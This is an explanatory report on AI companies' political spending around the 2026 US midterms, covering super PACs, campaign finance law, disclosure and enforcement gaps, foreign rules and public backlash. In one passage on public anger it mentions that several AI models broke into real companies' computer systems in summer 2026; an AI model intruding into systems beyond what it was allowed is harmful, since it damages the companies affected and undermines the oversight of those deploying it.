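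OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC the previous September. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not donated to Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone. His explanation may be partly right, but he was not a neutral observer, and the two companies differed in other ways. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, which allowed all lawful uses of the models, though OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also openly opposed the administration on state AI laws, and two weeks earlier it had announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action.

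Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, including those on good terms with the president. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, more than eight months after Hegseth's announcement.

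The government was using products from both SpaceX and Anthropic when each company fell out with it. Officials could not quickly replace SpaceX's rockets, but several companies were ready to sell the Pentagon an AI model. An AI developer with a large enough lead over its rivals might be as hard to replace as SpaceX. That would give it some protection that did not depend on gifts, but it would also give the government a stronger motive to take control of its technology.

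Companies that stay close to a president can also expect trouble from the other party. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times, 2026), by two campaigners, urges the new Democratic majorities to call AI executives before Congress. By their count, about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, lost their seats. Most of those defeats were probably due more to the national swing than to Palantir. But Democrats will control congressional investigations from January 2027, and Trump's term ends two years later, so the ties these companies paid to build with him may soon be worth much less.

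## Legal limits on political money and media ownership

US law limits gifts to candidates but not independent expenditures because of court rulings. Congress limited both in 1974, but the courts have since struck down the limits on spending while keeping most of those on gifts to candidates.

### What US law prohibits

| Federal rule | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution limits | Gifts to a candidate of more than $3,500 per election | Unlimited gifts to super PACs |
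| Ban on company gifts | Company money for federal candidates and parties | Company money for super PACs, nonprofits and presidential inaugurations |
| Ban on contractors' gifts | A federal contractor's money for candidates, parties and super PACs | Personal gifts from its executives and owners |
| Ban on foreign nationals | Foreign money in federal, state and local races for office | Lobbying, and ballot measures in many states |
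| Disclosure | Anonymous gifts made directly to super PACs | Gifts that pass through undisclosed-donor nonprofits |

The contractor ban matters to AI developers because many of them sell to the government. Anthropic was supplying the Pentagon when it first gave money to Public First Action, which may be one reason the donation's terms ruled out election spending. But the ban covers only the legal entity that holds the contract. In 2012 the oil company Chevron gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC, and the FEC dismissed a complaint because a subsidiary, not Chevron itself, held the federal contracts. Penalties can also be small. A Boston construction company that gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton paid a fine of $34,000.

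The ban on foreign nationals does not stop a company with foreign shareholders from spending, as long as the money comes from its American earnings and only Americans make the decisions. Gulf investment funds own stakes in several AI developers, so this exception could become important. Foreigners might also hide a gift by giving it through American relatives or friends. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance rules, alleges that the billionaire Julio Herrera Velutini gave $3.5 million to Trump's super PAC through his daughter, months before Trump pardoned him in January 2026. The FEC has been unable to act on the allegation because it has too few members.

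To convict someone of bribery, prosecutors have to prove an exchange of money for an official act. While governor of Virginia, Bob McDonnell accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman and arranged meetings for him with state officials. In 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned McDonnell's conviction, ruling that arranging a meeting is not by itself an official act, which leaves paying for access mostly legal.

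### Why independent expenditures have no limit

The 1974 law limited independent expenditures to $1,000 per candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down this limit and the limits on candidates' own spending because they restricted political speech. It kept the limits on contributions because a large gift could be payment for a favour. The justices thought independent advertisements were less likely to lead to such favours, since a candidate who has no say over an advertisement may not find it useful and so has less reason to repay the buyer.

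Spending limits on presidential candidates survived because they were voluntary. Candidates accepted them in return for public money, as Ansolabehere and colleagues explain. Barack Obama turned the money down for the 2008 general election so that he could spend more, and no major-party nominee has taken it since that year.

Until 2010, companies and unions could not pay for independent expenditures in federal elections. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, challenged the ban because it wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that companies and unions may spend as freely as individuals on independent expenditures, reasoning that such spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it.

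Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this argument to contributions in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges reasoned that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, contributions to a group that makes only independent expenditures cannot corrupt either, so the government could no longer limit such contributions to $5,000 a year. This ruling made super PACs possible. The government did not appeal, and the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether limits on contributions to super PACs are constitutional.

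This legal framework depends on the claim that politicians don't feel much obligation to people who support them independently. Fairshake operates on the opposite assumption, and legislators do seem to pay attention to its money. In Buckley's defence, it is hard to write a law that stops a billionaire from buying advertisements without also stopping a newspaper from publishing its opinions.

### Coordination and the 2026 ruling on parties

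If a super PAC plans its advertising with a candidate, the law treats the spending as a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. In practice the two can still cooperate quite closely. Candidates post video footage and suggested messages on public web pages for friendly groups to use. In 2024 the FEC issued an advisory opinion that allowed outside groups to plan door-to-door canvassing with a campaign, and Musk's super PAC then did much of the canvassing for Trump. The Campaign Legal Center sued over the opinion in May 2026, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the opinion lets candidates outsource and conceal millions of dollars of campaign spending.

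Political parties may now spend unlimited amounts in coordination with their candidates. Until 2026 this spending was capped for each candidate. In 2024 the cap was about $62,000 for most House seats and between $124,000 and $3.8 million for Senate seats, depending on the state's population. The Supreme Court struck down these limits in *NRSC v. FEC* on 30 June 2026 by a 6–3 vote (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, 2026). Republican committees and two candidates, one of them JD Vance, had brought the case in November 2022.

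The law firm Covington (2026) expects the ruling to shift power towards national parties. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) predict that parties will attract more donations but that super PACs and nonprofits will remain popular. The prediction about super PACs seems right for the largest donors. The ruling did not change contribution limits, which allow a person to give each national party committee $44,300 a year for general purposes. Someone who gave the maximum to all three Republican committees for two years would contribute $265,800, less than a thousandth of the $486 million that Musk gave to super PACs in the 2026 cycle. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, notes that super PACs are still barred from coordinating with candidates or parties.

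The Court's reasoning may matter more than the result. In 2001 it had accepted the limits partly because they reduced donors' "undue influence" on officeholders. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of it. Congress therefore may not limit a donor's spending just because it makes legislators nervous about crossing the donor, if there is no agreement between them.

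### How spenders avoid disclosure

Some donors hide their identities by giving to super PACs through nonprofits. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the nonprofit Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. Anthropic had by then given the nonprofit $40 million, but none of it for elections, so the $24.3 million presumably came from other donors, whom the public can't identify. Late in the campaign, Democratic super PACs also received at least $26 million from a nonprofit that had existed for only a few weeks, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

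Donors can also stay anonymous until after an election by giving late. Super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but they name their donors only in periodic reports. The last report before the 2026 midterms covered gifts up to 14 October, and the next was not due until 3 December, a month after the vote. In primaries, a group can time its creation so that its first donor report is due after the vote. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes a super PAC, Lead Left, that spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries without revealing its donors before the votes. Press reports suggested that Republicans were funding it to get weaker opponents.

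Most of Leading the Future's donors are publicly known, but the companies that work for it are not. In a complaint to the FEC on 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) said that Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, had sent 97% of its spending to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and its Republican one, American Mission, had sent 94% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025. Neither had a website, and both had mail-centre addresses in Nevada. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and even bank fees.

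The complaint covered $10.5 million. By late October the total had grown to $38.7 million, with $21.3 million going through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to The Intercept's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies are shells, so the super PACs must name the businesses that did the work. Leading the Future says its practices are legal, and no regulator or court has decided the question.

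Political consultants usually work for only one party, so some may not want to be publicly linked to a network that supports both, especially one that opposes popular AI rules. That would be a fairly harmless reason for secrecy. But vendors' names also help outsiders detect coordination, because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can pass plans between them. Nothing in the complaint suggests that this happened here.

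### Enforcement

The FEC needs the votes of four of its six commissioners to investigate a complaint or impose a fine. It has had fewer than four members, and therefore no quorum, since 1 May 2025, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing*. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the three earlier periods without a quorum lasted about 21 months in total, and the current one has already lasted 19. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 cases are waiting and that nearly a third are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case.

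On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and the full Senate will probably confirm them. The commission would then have two members from each party, so it could penalise someone only if all four agreed. Such agreement has been rare in important cases even with a full commission. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* counted almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the FEC's lawyers had recommended and the commissioners had blocked. One dismissed complaint concerned payments that the campaign had routed through a few companies, much as Leading the Future later did. When the Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued over that dismissal, it warned that other campaigns would copy the method.

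The FEC received the complaint about Leading the Future seven weeks before the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, and had not acted on it when the midterms ended. The five-year statute of limitations on the network's first payments, made in December 2025, will expire in December 2030, after two more federal general elections. If the FEC does not act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the agency, and eventually the spender, but this can also take years. A donor who wants to influence a particular election may therefore treat even a certain penalty as a campaign expense.

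Prosecutors can act without the FEC, and they have sent people to prison. Ryan Salame, an executive at the crypto exchange FTX, pleaded guilty to making illegal political donations in other people's interests and running an unlicensed money business, and was sentenced to seven and a half years in 2024. In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to a nonprofit that the politician Larry Householder secretly controlled. He used the money to become speaker of the state house, then passed a law in 2019 that bailed out the company's nuclear plants for more than $1 billion. The FBI arrested him a year later, and he received a 20-year sentence in 2023. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021, before the plants had collected them. However, federal prosecutors answer to the president, so they may be less likely to charge a donor on good terms with the White House.

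### State attempts to limit super PACs

In November 2024 nearly 75% of Maine's voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on gifts to any political committee for independent expenditures in state and local races. The limit's supporters want the courts to reconsider *SpeechNow*. They argue that even if a super PAC's advertising is independent, a donor could promise it a large gift in return for a favour from the candidate it supports. Prosecutors made a similar accusation against Senator Bob Menendez in 2015, over $600,000 that a donor had given to a super PAC, but the jury could not agree on a verdict.

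A federal judge permanently blocked the Maine law in July 2025. In her view, *Citizens United* "forecloses" such limits (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine’s New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*). Equal Citizens (2025), which defends the law, replies that the Supreme Court has consistently upheld contribution limits to prevent corrupt exchanges. *NRSC v. FEC* leaves room for that argument, since preventing such exchanges is the only purpose the Court still accepts for limits. However, the same justices have been striking down limits for years. The case was still before an appeals court in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief against the law, and one of its lawyers was Andrew Woodson, now a nominee to the FEC.

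Montana has tried a different approach. Because states create corporations and decide what powers to give them, Initiative 194 withdraws the power of corporations, including nonprofits, to spend money on politics. About 65% of voters approved it on 3 November 2026, in a state that Trump had won by nearly 20 points, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). Critics doubt that the Supreme Court will accept the theory, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*. In 2012 the Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate political spending without hearing oral argument.

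A national rule like Montana's would restrict only some AI money. Of the roughly $125 million that Leading the Future had raised by spring 2026, the Campaign Legal Center's complaint attributes $50 million to the firm Andreessen Horowitz and nearly all the rest to four individuals. Montana's initiative relies on states' power over the corporations they create, so its theory does not apply to individuals. Maine's limit would apply to both the firm and the individuals, but a billionaire could still buy advertisements directly. Stopping that would require either a Supreme Court decision overturning *Buckley* or a constitutional amendment, which 38 states must ratify.

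### Rules on buying media

No US law stops an AI company from buying a newspaper, website or social media platform because of its politics. Large purchases need antitrust review, though, in which officials assess whether the deal would reduce competition. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses television and radio stations and must approve any change of owner. In 2004 Congress barred any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of American households. The FCC has loosened other ownership rules, and in 2017 it dropped a 1975 ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same city.

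| Purchase | Main legal obstacle | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, by Musk | Antitrust waiting period | About 5 weeks | Cleared |
| Paramount, by the Ellisons | FCC approval | 12 months | Approved with conditions |
| Tribune's television stations, by Sinclair | FCC approval | 15 months | Abandoned |
| Time Warner, by AT&T | Justice Department lawsuit | 20 months | Completed after trial |
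| TikTok's US business, by Oracle and others | Order to end Chinese control | 5 years and 5 months | New owners took control |

The first four times run from the agreement, and TikTok's runs from Trump's first order in August 2020. All these times include ordinary paperwork, so the law caused only part of each delay. Twitter's sale took six months mainly because Musk tried to withdraw from it. Sinclair's purchase failed after the FCC questioned whether it would really give up control of the stations it had promised to sell.

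Politics can affect these reviews. Trump had attacked Time Warner's CNN for years before his Justice Department sued to stop the sale. Officials denied any connection, and a judge found their antitrust case weak. To win approval in 2025, Paramount's buyers promised to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias at CBS. A buyer on good terms with the government may therefore win approval much more easily than an opponent would.

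Foreign buyers face further rules. US law presumes that foreigners should not own more than 25% of a company that controls a broadcast licence, although the FCC can allow more. Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy the television stations on which he built the Fox network. A government committee can review foreign purchases of other companies on national security grounds. Britain has gone further with newspapers. Parliament barred foreign states from controlling them after a fund backed by Abu Dhabi tried to take over the *Telegraph* in 2023, and the paper still had no permanent new owner two years later.

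None of these rules applies when an owner changes a feed or AI assistant that the company already runs. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected speech. It is unclear whether the same protection covers an assistant's answers, but a law requiring feeds or assistants to be politically balanced would probably face a serious challenge.

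### Limits in other countries

Many democracies restrict exactly the kind of spending that US courts protect. The table gives recent national rules in simplified form.

| Country | Company gifts to parties or candidates | Limit on a person's gifts | Outside groups' campaign spending | Paid television advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Illegal in federal races | $3,500 per election to a candidate | Unlimited | Legal |
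| United Kingdom | Legal | No general limit | Under £1 million per group | Illegal |
| France | Illegal | €4,600 per election to candidates | Largely illegal | Illegal |
| Canada | Illegal | C$1,775 a year to a party | About C$600,000 per group | Legal |
| Brazil | Illegal | 10% of the previous year's income | Largely illegal | Illegal |

In 2004, Canada's Supreme Court upheld spending limits for outside groups, reasoning that the richest voices might otherwise drown out the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected that argument in *Buckley*. Crypto super PACs spent more on Ohio's 2026 Senate race than a hundred outside groups combined could legally spend on a whole Canadian election.

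British law limits a party's spending to about £34 million in the year before a general election, but one person may supply any share of it. In 2025 the crypto investor Christopher Harborne gave £9 million to Reform UK, about a quarter of that limit. Because the limit is low, a single rich donor can matter more to a British party than to an American one.

French law is stricter, but its enforcement is slow as well. President Nicolas Sarkozy's 2012 campaign spent nearly twice the legal maximum of €22.5 million, and he lost the election. A court convicted him in 2021, and his last appeal failed in November 2025, more than 13 years after the vote. Campaign rules have also not kept rich media owners out of French politics. The billionaire Vincent Bolloré turned a struggling news channel into the conservative CNews, which became the most watched news channel in France.

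The European Union's rules on political advertising, in force since 10 October 2025, require each advertisement to carry a label naming its sponsor and the election it concerns, and information about how much the sponsor paid. Advertisers need people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertisements in the three months before a vote. The rules do not limit spending, but Google and Meta decided they were too hard to follow and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. Parties there now depend more on unpaid posts, which probably gives more power to the people who control the platforms' ranking software.

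### Do the limits change anything?

About half of the US states had banned companies from making independent expenditures in state elections. *Citizens United* ended all of these bans at once, so researchers could compare those states with the ones that had no ban. Nour Abdul-Razzak, Carlo Prato and Stephane Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, found that Republicans did better in state legislative elections where the bans had ended, especially in states with weak unions and strong business interests. An earlier study by Tilman Klumpp and colleagues estimated that the ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points.

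Policy seems to have changed too. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (2021), Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines used the unaffected states to predict which policies the affected states would have adopted if they had kept their bans. The affected states adopted more policies that favoured companies than predicted. The researchers found no such change on issues that mattered little to companies, which makes a general shift to the right a less likely explanation.

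These findings look surprising given the small effects of campaign spending in congressional races, but state legislative campaigns are often cheap and their candidates little known, so an outside group can easily double what one side spends. If the formula from the campaign spending section applies to these races, doubling a side's spending would raise its vote share by between 0.5 and 4 percentage points. Legislators may also have become friendlier to companies that had not yet spent anything. The studies' main weakness is that the ruling came ten months before a Republican landslide that let the party redraw many states' districts. If the landslide was, for some unrelated reason, stronger in states that had had bans, the studies would overestimate the ruling's effect.

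Before the 2016 local elections, Brazil capped mayoral candidates' spending using a formula based on each town's spending four years earlier. A quirk of the formula gave some towns noticeably stricter limits than others that were almost identical. Eric Avis and colleagues (2022) found in *Money and Politics* that stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to be reelected. Alexander Fouirnaies found that in British elections since 1885, higher spending limits led to fewer candidates and a larger advantage for incumbents.

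Spending limits can reduce the advantage of money, at least where they cover most campaign spending. A US state that capped candidates' spending but not super PACs' might increase that advantage, because candidates would depend more on outside groups.

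## Public backlash against large political spending

US law does little to stop a rich company from spending heavily on politics. Public anger may deter it more, because spending that people notice can leave the company worse off than if it had spent nothing.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that managers have less influence over policy when voters care about the issue. Large French and German companies were once similarly well protected from hostile takeovers. French managers gave up much of this protection while German managers kept theirs, and Culpepper argues that the rules in each country followed what managers wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little to gain by opposing managers, and both politicians and journalists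 relied on managers to explain a technical subject. Executive pay made voters angry, and politicians were much more willing to impose pay rules that managers disliked.

Culpepper concludes that business usually wins when an issue has low salience, meaning the public hardly notices it or doesn't much care. When salience rises, companies still have their lobbyists and expertise, but a politician can win votes by ignoring them.

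### Does AI policy fit?

The fight over state AI laws fits this pattern quite well. The House passed a ban on these laws while few people were watching, and the Senate removed it after governors and child safety groups drew attention to it. Some of the companies' better results came from private negotiation, such as the changes New York's governor made to the RAISE Act before signing it.

The voluntary safety agreement of September 2026 fits less well with the idea that public attention weakens corporate influence. Technology executives negotiated it with President Trump amid heavy publicity, when many people were already worried about AI, and still got terms they liked. Public attention may still work against them later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the agreement but predicted that calls for restrictions would continue.

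It is also hard to tell whether highly visible campaigns cause defeats. A company has no need to advertise about a rule that the public is ignoring, so it may start spending publicly only once it is losing. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Wired that he was giving more to politics because public opinion was turning against AI. In his case, the backlash seems to have preceded at least some of the donations.

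A super PAC can frighten legislators only if they know about its money, and that publicity was riskier for Leading the Future than it had been for Fairshake.

### How the attacks on Alex Bores helped him

Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in New York shows how an attack can help its target. It made Bores better known and gave him an opponent to campaign against. After losing, he said that a few "AI oligarchs" had tried to make people afraid of standing up to them, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Micah Lasher, who beat him, had backed the same AI law as Bores without attracting similar attacks.

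Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but politicians elsewhere were also talking about the money by then. Senator Bernie Sanders objected to the industry's election spending when he met Altman in June, Fortune reported.

The attacks also drew in money from the other side. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it cited the "vast resources" already going to groups that opposed stronger regulation. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, set up a super PAC that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in the autumn a new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who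 wrote California's AI safety bills and was running for Congress. Some of these donors would have spent money anyway because they had long wanted stricter rules, but Leading the Future gave them a reason to do it in this election.

Both AI networks spent much less in the general election than in the primaries. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, and Dayen suggests that rich donors held back because their help might hurt a candidate. These explanations are plausible, but spending on safe seats doesn't prove that the groups feared a backlash, since Fairshake also backed many favourites in 2024, when it faced little backlash.

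### What happens when voters learn who paid

Several experiments have tested whether voters discount an advertisement once they know who is behind it. In 2012 Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov showed people an attack advertisement and varied the sponsor. The attack worked better overall when the sponsor was an unknown group rather than the opposing candidate, because viewers who disliked the attack blamed the candidate for sponsoring it but had no reason to do so when the sponsor was a group.

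Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) also varied whether viewers learned about the group's donors. The group's attack advertisement again worked better than the candidate's when viewers knew nothing about the donors, but only about as well when viewers had learned about them. In an earlier experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013), people who learned about the donors became more supportive of the candidate under attack, though the effect depended on how the researchers presented the information.

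These experiments showed the donors' names to people who had just seen the advertisement. In a real campaign, most viewers never look up who paid. Arthur Lupia (1994) studied an election in which many voters did know, the 1988 California vote on five complicated car insurance measures. The insurance industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurers supported voted much as well-informed people did. The industry's main proposal won only about a quarter of the vote, while a consumer group's measure passed even though its supporters spent far less.

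Even a small backlash could cancel out an advertisement's effect. Suppose an advertisement wins over 0.13% of the voters it reaches, Kalla and Broockman's average for contact shortly before a general election. If one in ten of the voters it reaches also learns that an AI super PAC paid for it, the gain disappears once 1.3% of that tenth switch to the other candidate. In a primary, where the mail experiment found an effect of 1.40 points, 14% of that tenth would have to switch. Backlash is therefore a greater risk in general elections, where the spending has the least effect.

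In October 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reported a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres. Guardrails Action, the organisation behind the survey, campaigns against AI companies' political influence. The survey's questions also encouraged disapproval, and people who tell a survey they disapprove of a donor often vote for their usual party anyway. I would treat these figures as evidence that AI money is unpopular, but not as a forecast of how many votes candidates would lose by taking it.

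Americans dislike political money in general. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 80% said large donors have too much influence over members of Congress, and 72% wanted limits on campaign spending. The large majorities for Maine's limits in 2024 and Montana's in 2026 suggest that these views are sincere. However, voters who dislike super PACs usually have to choose between candidates who both benefit from them.

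### Staff, donors and customers

Leading the Future had said that Greg Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second half never came. OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity.

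*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June an OpenAI executive showed staff a draft blog post about the company's politics. The published version said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time", which leaves him free to give later. In July a group of employees said they would contribute more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

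The employees' money was tiny compared with Brockman's, so they must have influenced him in some other way. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and OpenAI's main rival is well known for supporting the rules that many of them want. An AI company with a large lead might worry less about staff leaving for a competitor, and might need fewer of them if AI systems did more of the research.

Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, had also given to Leading the Future. In October Politico quoted an adviser, Jay Carney, as saying that Conway regretted the donation. Hashim and Irwin think the network alienated donors from both parties by making partisan moves, as Fairshake had done. Conway had broken with Fairshake in August 2024 because it was spending against Sherrod Brown, but Fairshake continued to do so and Brown lost.

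Leading the Future and its new super PAC for promoting data centres, Building the Future, reported no new donations between July and September 2026. One quarter is weak evidence of a donor revolt. A few donors had supplied nearly all of the network's money in large instalments, and it finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, so it had little need to ask for more.

Customers have done less to protest. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had announced the previous autumn, and some of them may never have cancelled. Much of the anger was about Brockman's gift to Trump's super PAC rather than his gift to Leading the Future.

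In July 2010 the retailer Target gave $150,000 to a group supporting a Minnesota candidate for governor who opposed same-sex marriage. Customers and employees protested, and the chief executive apologised within weeks. Unhappy customers could shop elsewhere the same day, but a business that has built its software around one AI developer's models would find it harder to leave.

Altman conceded in an interview with Politico in early October that the industry's campaign spending was clearly not working, according to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview. He did not think the money would improve people's attitudes to AI, and said companies should deal with the problems that actually worried people. The admission is striking because OpenAI's president helped to pay for the campaign. But Altman was also trying to distance OpenAI from Leading the Future,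 and a super PAC that fails to win over the public could still frighten some members of Congress.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The measures were spread across ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others banned all data centres. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures rather than 41.

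The places that voted were not typical of the country, because people usually organise a ballot measure where a project is planned nearby and many residents already oppose it. But opposition was broad in Ohio, where an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of people favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

Voters rejected data centres for reasons that had little to do with campaign donations. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which it notes Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. In Texas, Democrats campaigned against a state tax break for data centres that may cost $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across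 the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso says rural voters resented seeing the state help data centres while schools closed for lack of money.

Most of these towns probably never saw a campaign like Uber and Lyft's for Proposition 22, so the results don't show what heavy spending could have done. But they do show how local costs can make AI matter to voters, including people who may have strong opinions about their electricity bills but none about federal preemption.

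### Anger at AI or anger at its money?

Most of the public anger about AI would probably exist without the super PACs. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, two years before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. It was 50% in 2025, when only 10% were more excited than concerned. Several AI models also broke into real companies' computer systems in the summer of 2026, which gave people a new reason to worry as the election campaign was starting.

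Bores's side had more AI money than the other side, yet his vote seems to have risen, which suggests that voters were not mainly punishing AI money. In Texas, Leading the Future's preferred candidates won several Republican primaries. Voters in these contests either didn't know about the money or cared more about other things.

Democrats' attack lines in November were also mostly about data centres. In Ohio, Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers", a label much like "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina. Donations from the industry can make such a label more believable, but opponents can also use it against a candidate who supports data centres and has received no money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. The national swing towards the party makes it hard to say how much it helped.

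OpenAI's employees, by contrast, were plainly objecting to the political spending. They had chosen to work on AI, so hostility to the technology is unlikely to explain their protest. The best evidence of a backlash against the spending itself therefore comes from people inside the industry. They were few, but they knew exactly who had paid and for what, and Brockman could not easily ignore them.

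### How fast the backlash formed

The table starts from Leading the Future's launch in late August 2025.

| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic announces its gift to Public First Action | 6 |
| End of March 2026 | Brockman's second $25 million has not arrived | 7 |
| June 2026 | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more | 10 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI employees back a rival super PAC | 11 |
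| October 2026 | Leading the Future reports a quarter with no donations | 14 |
| January 2027 | New members of Congress take their seats | 16 |

The backlash was well under way before any member the network helped elect in November could cast a vote. Rival donors and employees can act within weeks or months, while spending on congressional elections cannot add votes in Congress until the winners take office. Anyone who spends on these elections to influence a salient issue gives opponents more than a year to respond.

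### Will it last?

Public anger at companies often fades before the companies change much. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, many large companies stopped giving to Republicans who had voted against certifying the election result, but many had resumed within about a year. Anger over data centres may last longer because residents keep seeing the buildings and paying the electricity bills. It could also fade if electricity prices fell or developers built elsewhere.

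Spenders can also hide their identities. The experiments suggest that an unfamiliar group may persuade people better than a candidate can, as long as nobody knows who its donors are. Sledge notes that AIPAC concealed its spending in 2026, after that spending had become controversial among Democrats. An AI company could do the same through nonprofits that don't disclose their donors or super PACs that appear shortly before a vote. However, secrecy makes it harder to threaten legislators unless someone tells them privately where the money came from.

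It is even easier to change the subject, as the AI networks often did already in their advertisements. A network can also support candidates whose positions make it look less hostile to regulation. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. This may make a network less controversial, but it conflicts with the goal of obtaining lighter rules.

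The crypto industry's experience in 2024 is the best reason to doubt that large political spending always provokes a backlash. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more that year than the AI super PACs spent on candidates in 2026, and met little organised resistance. Few voters cared about crypto, no rival network wanted to fund the other side, and people in the industry mostly shared Fairshake's goals. AI companies had none of these advantages in 2026. They might gain some of them if they agreed on policy, because the largest funder opposing Leading the Future was another AI developer.

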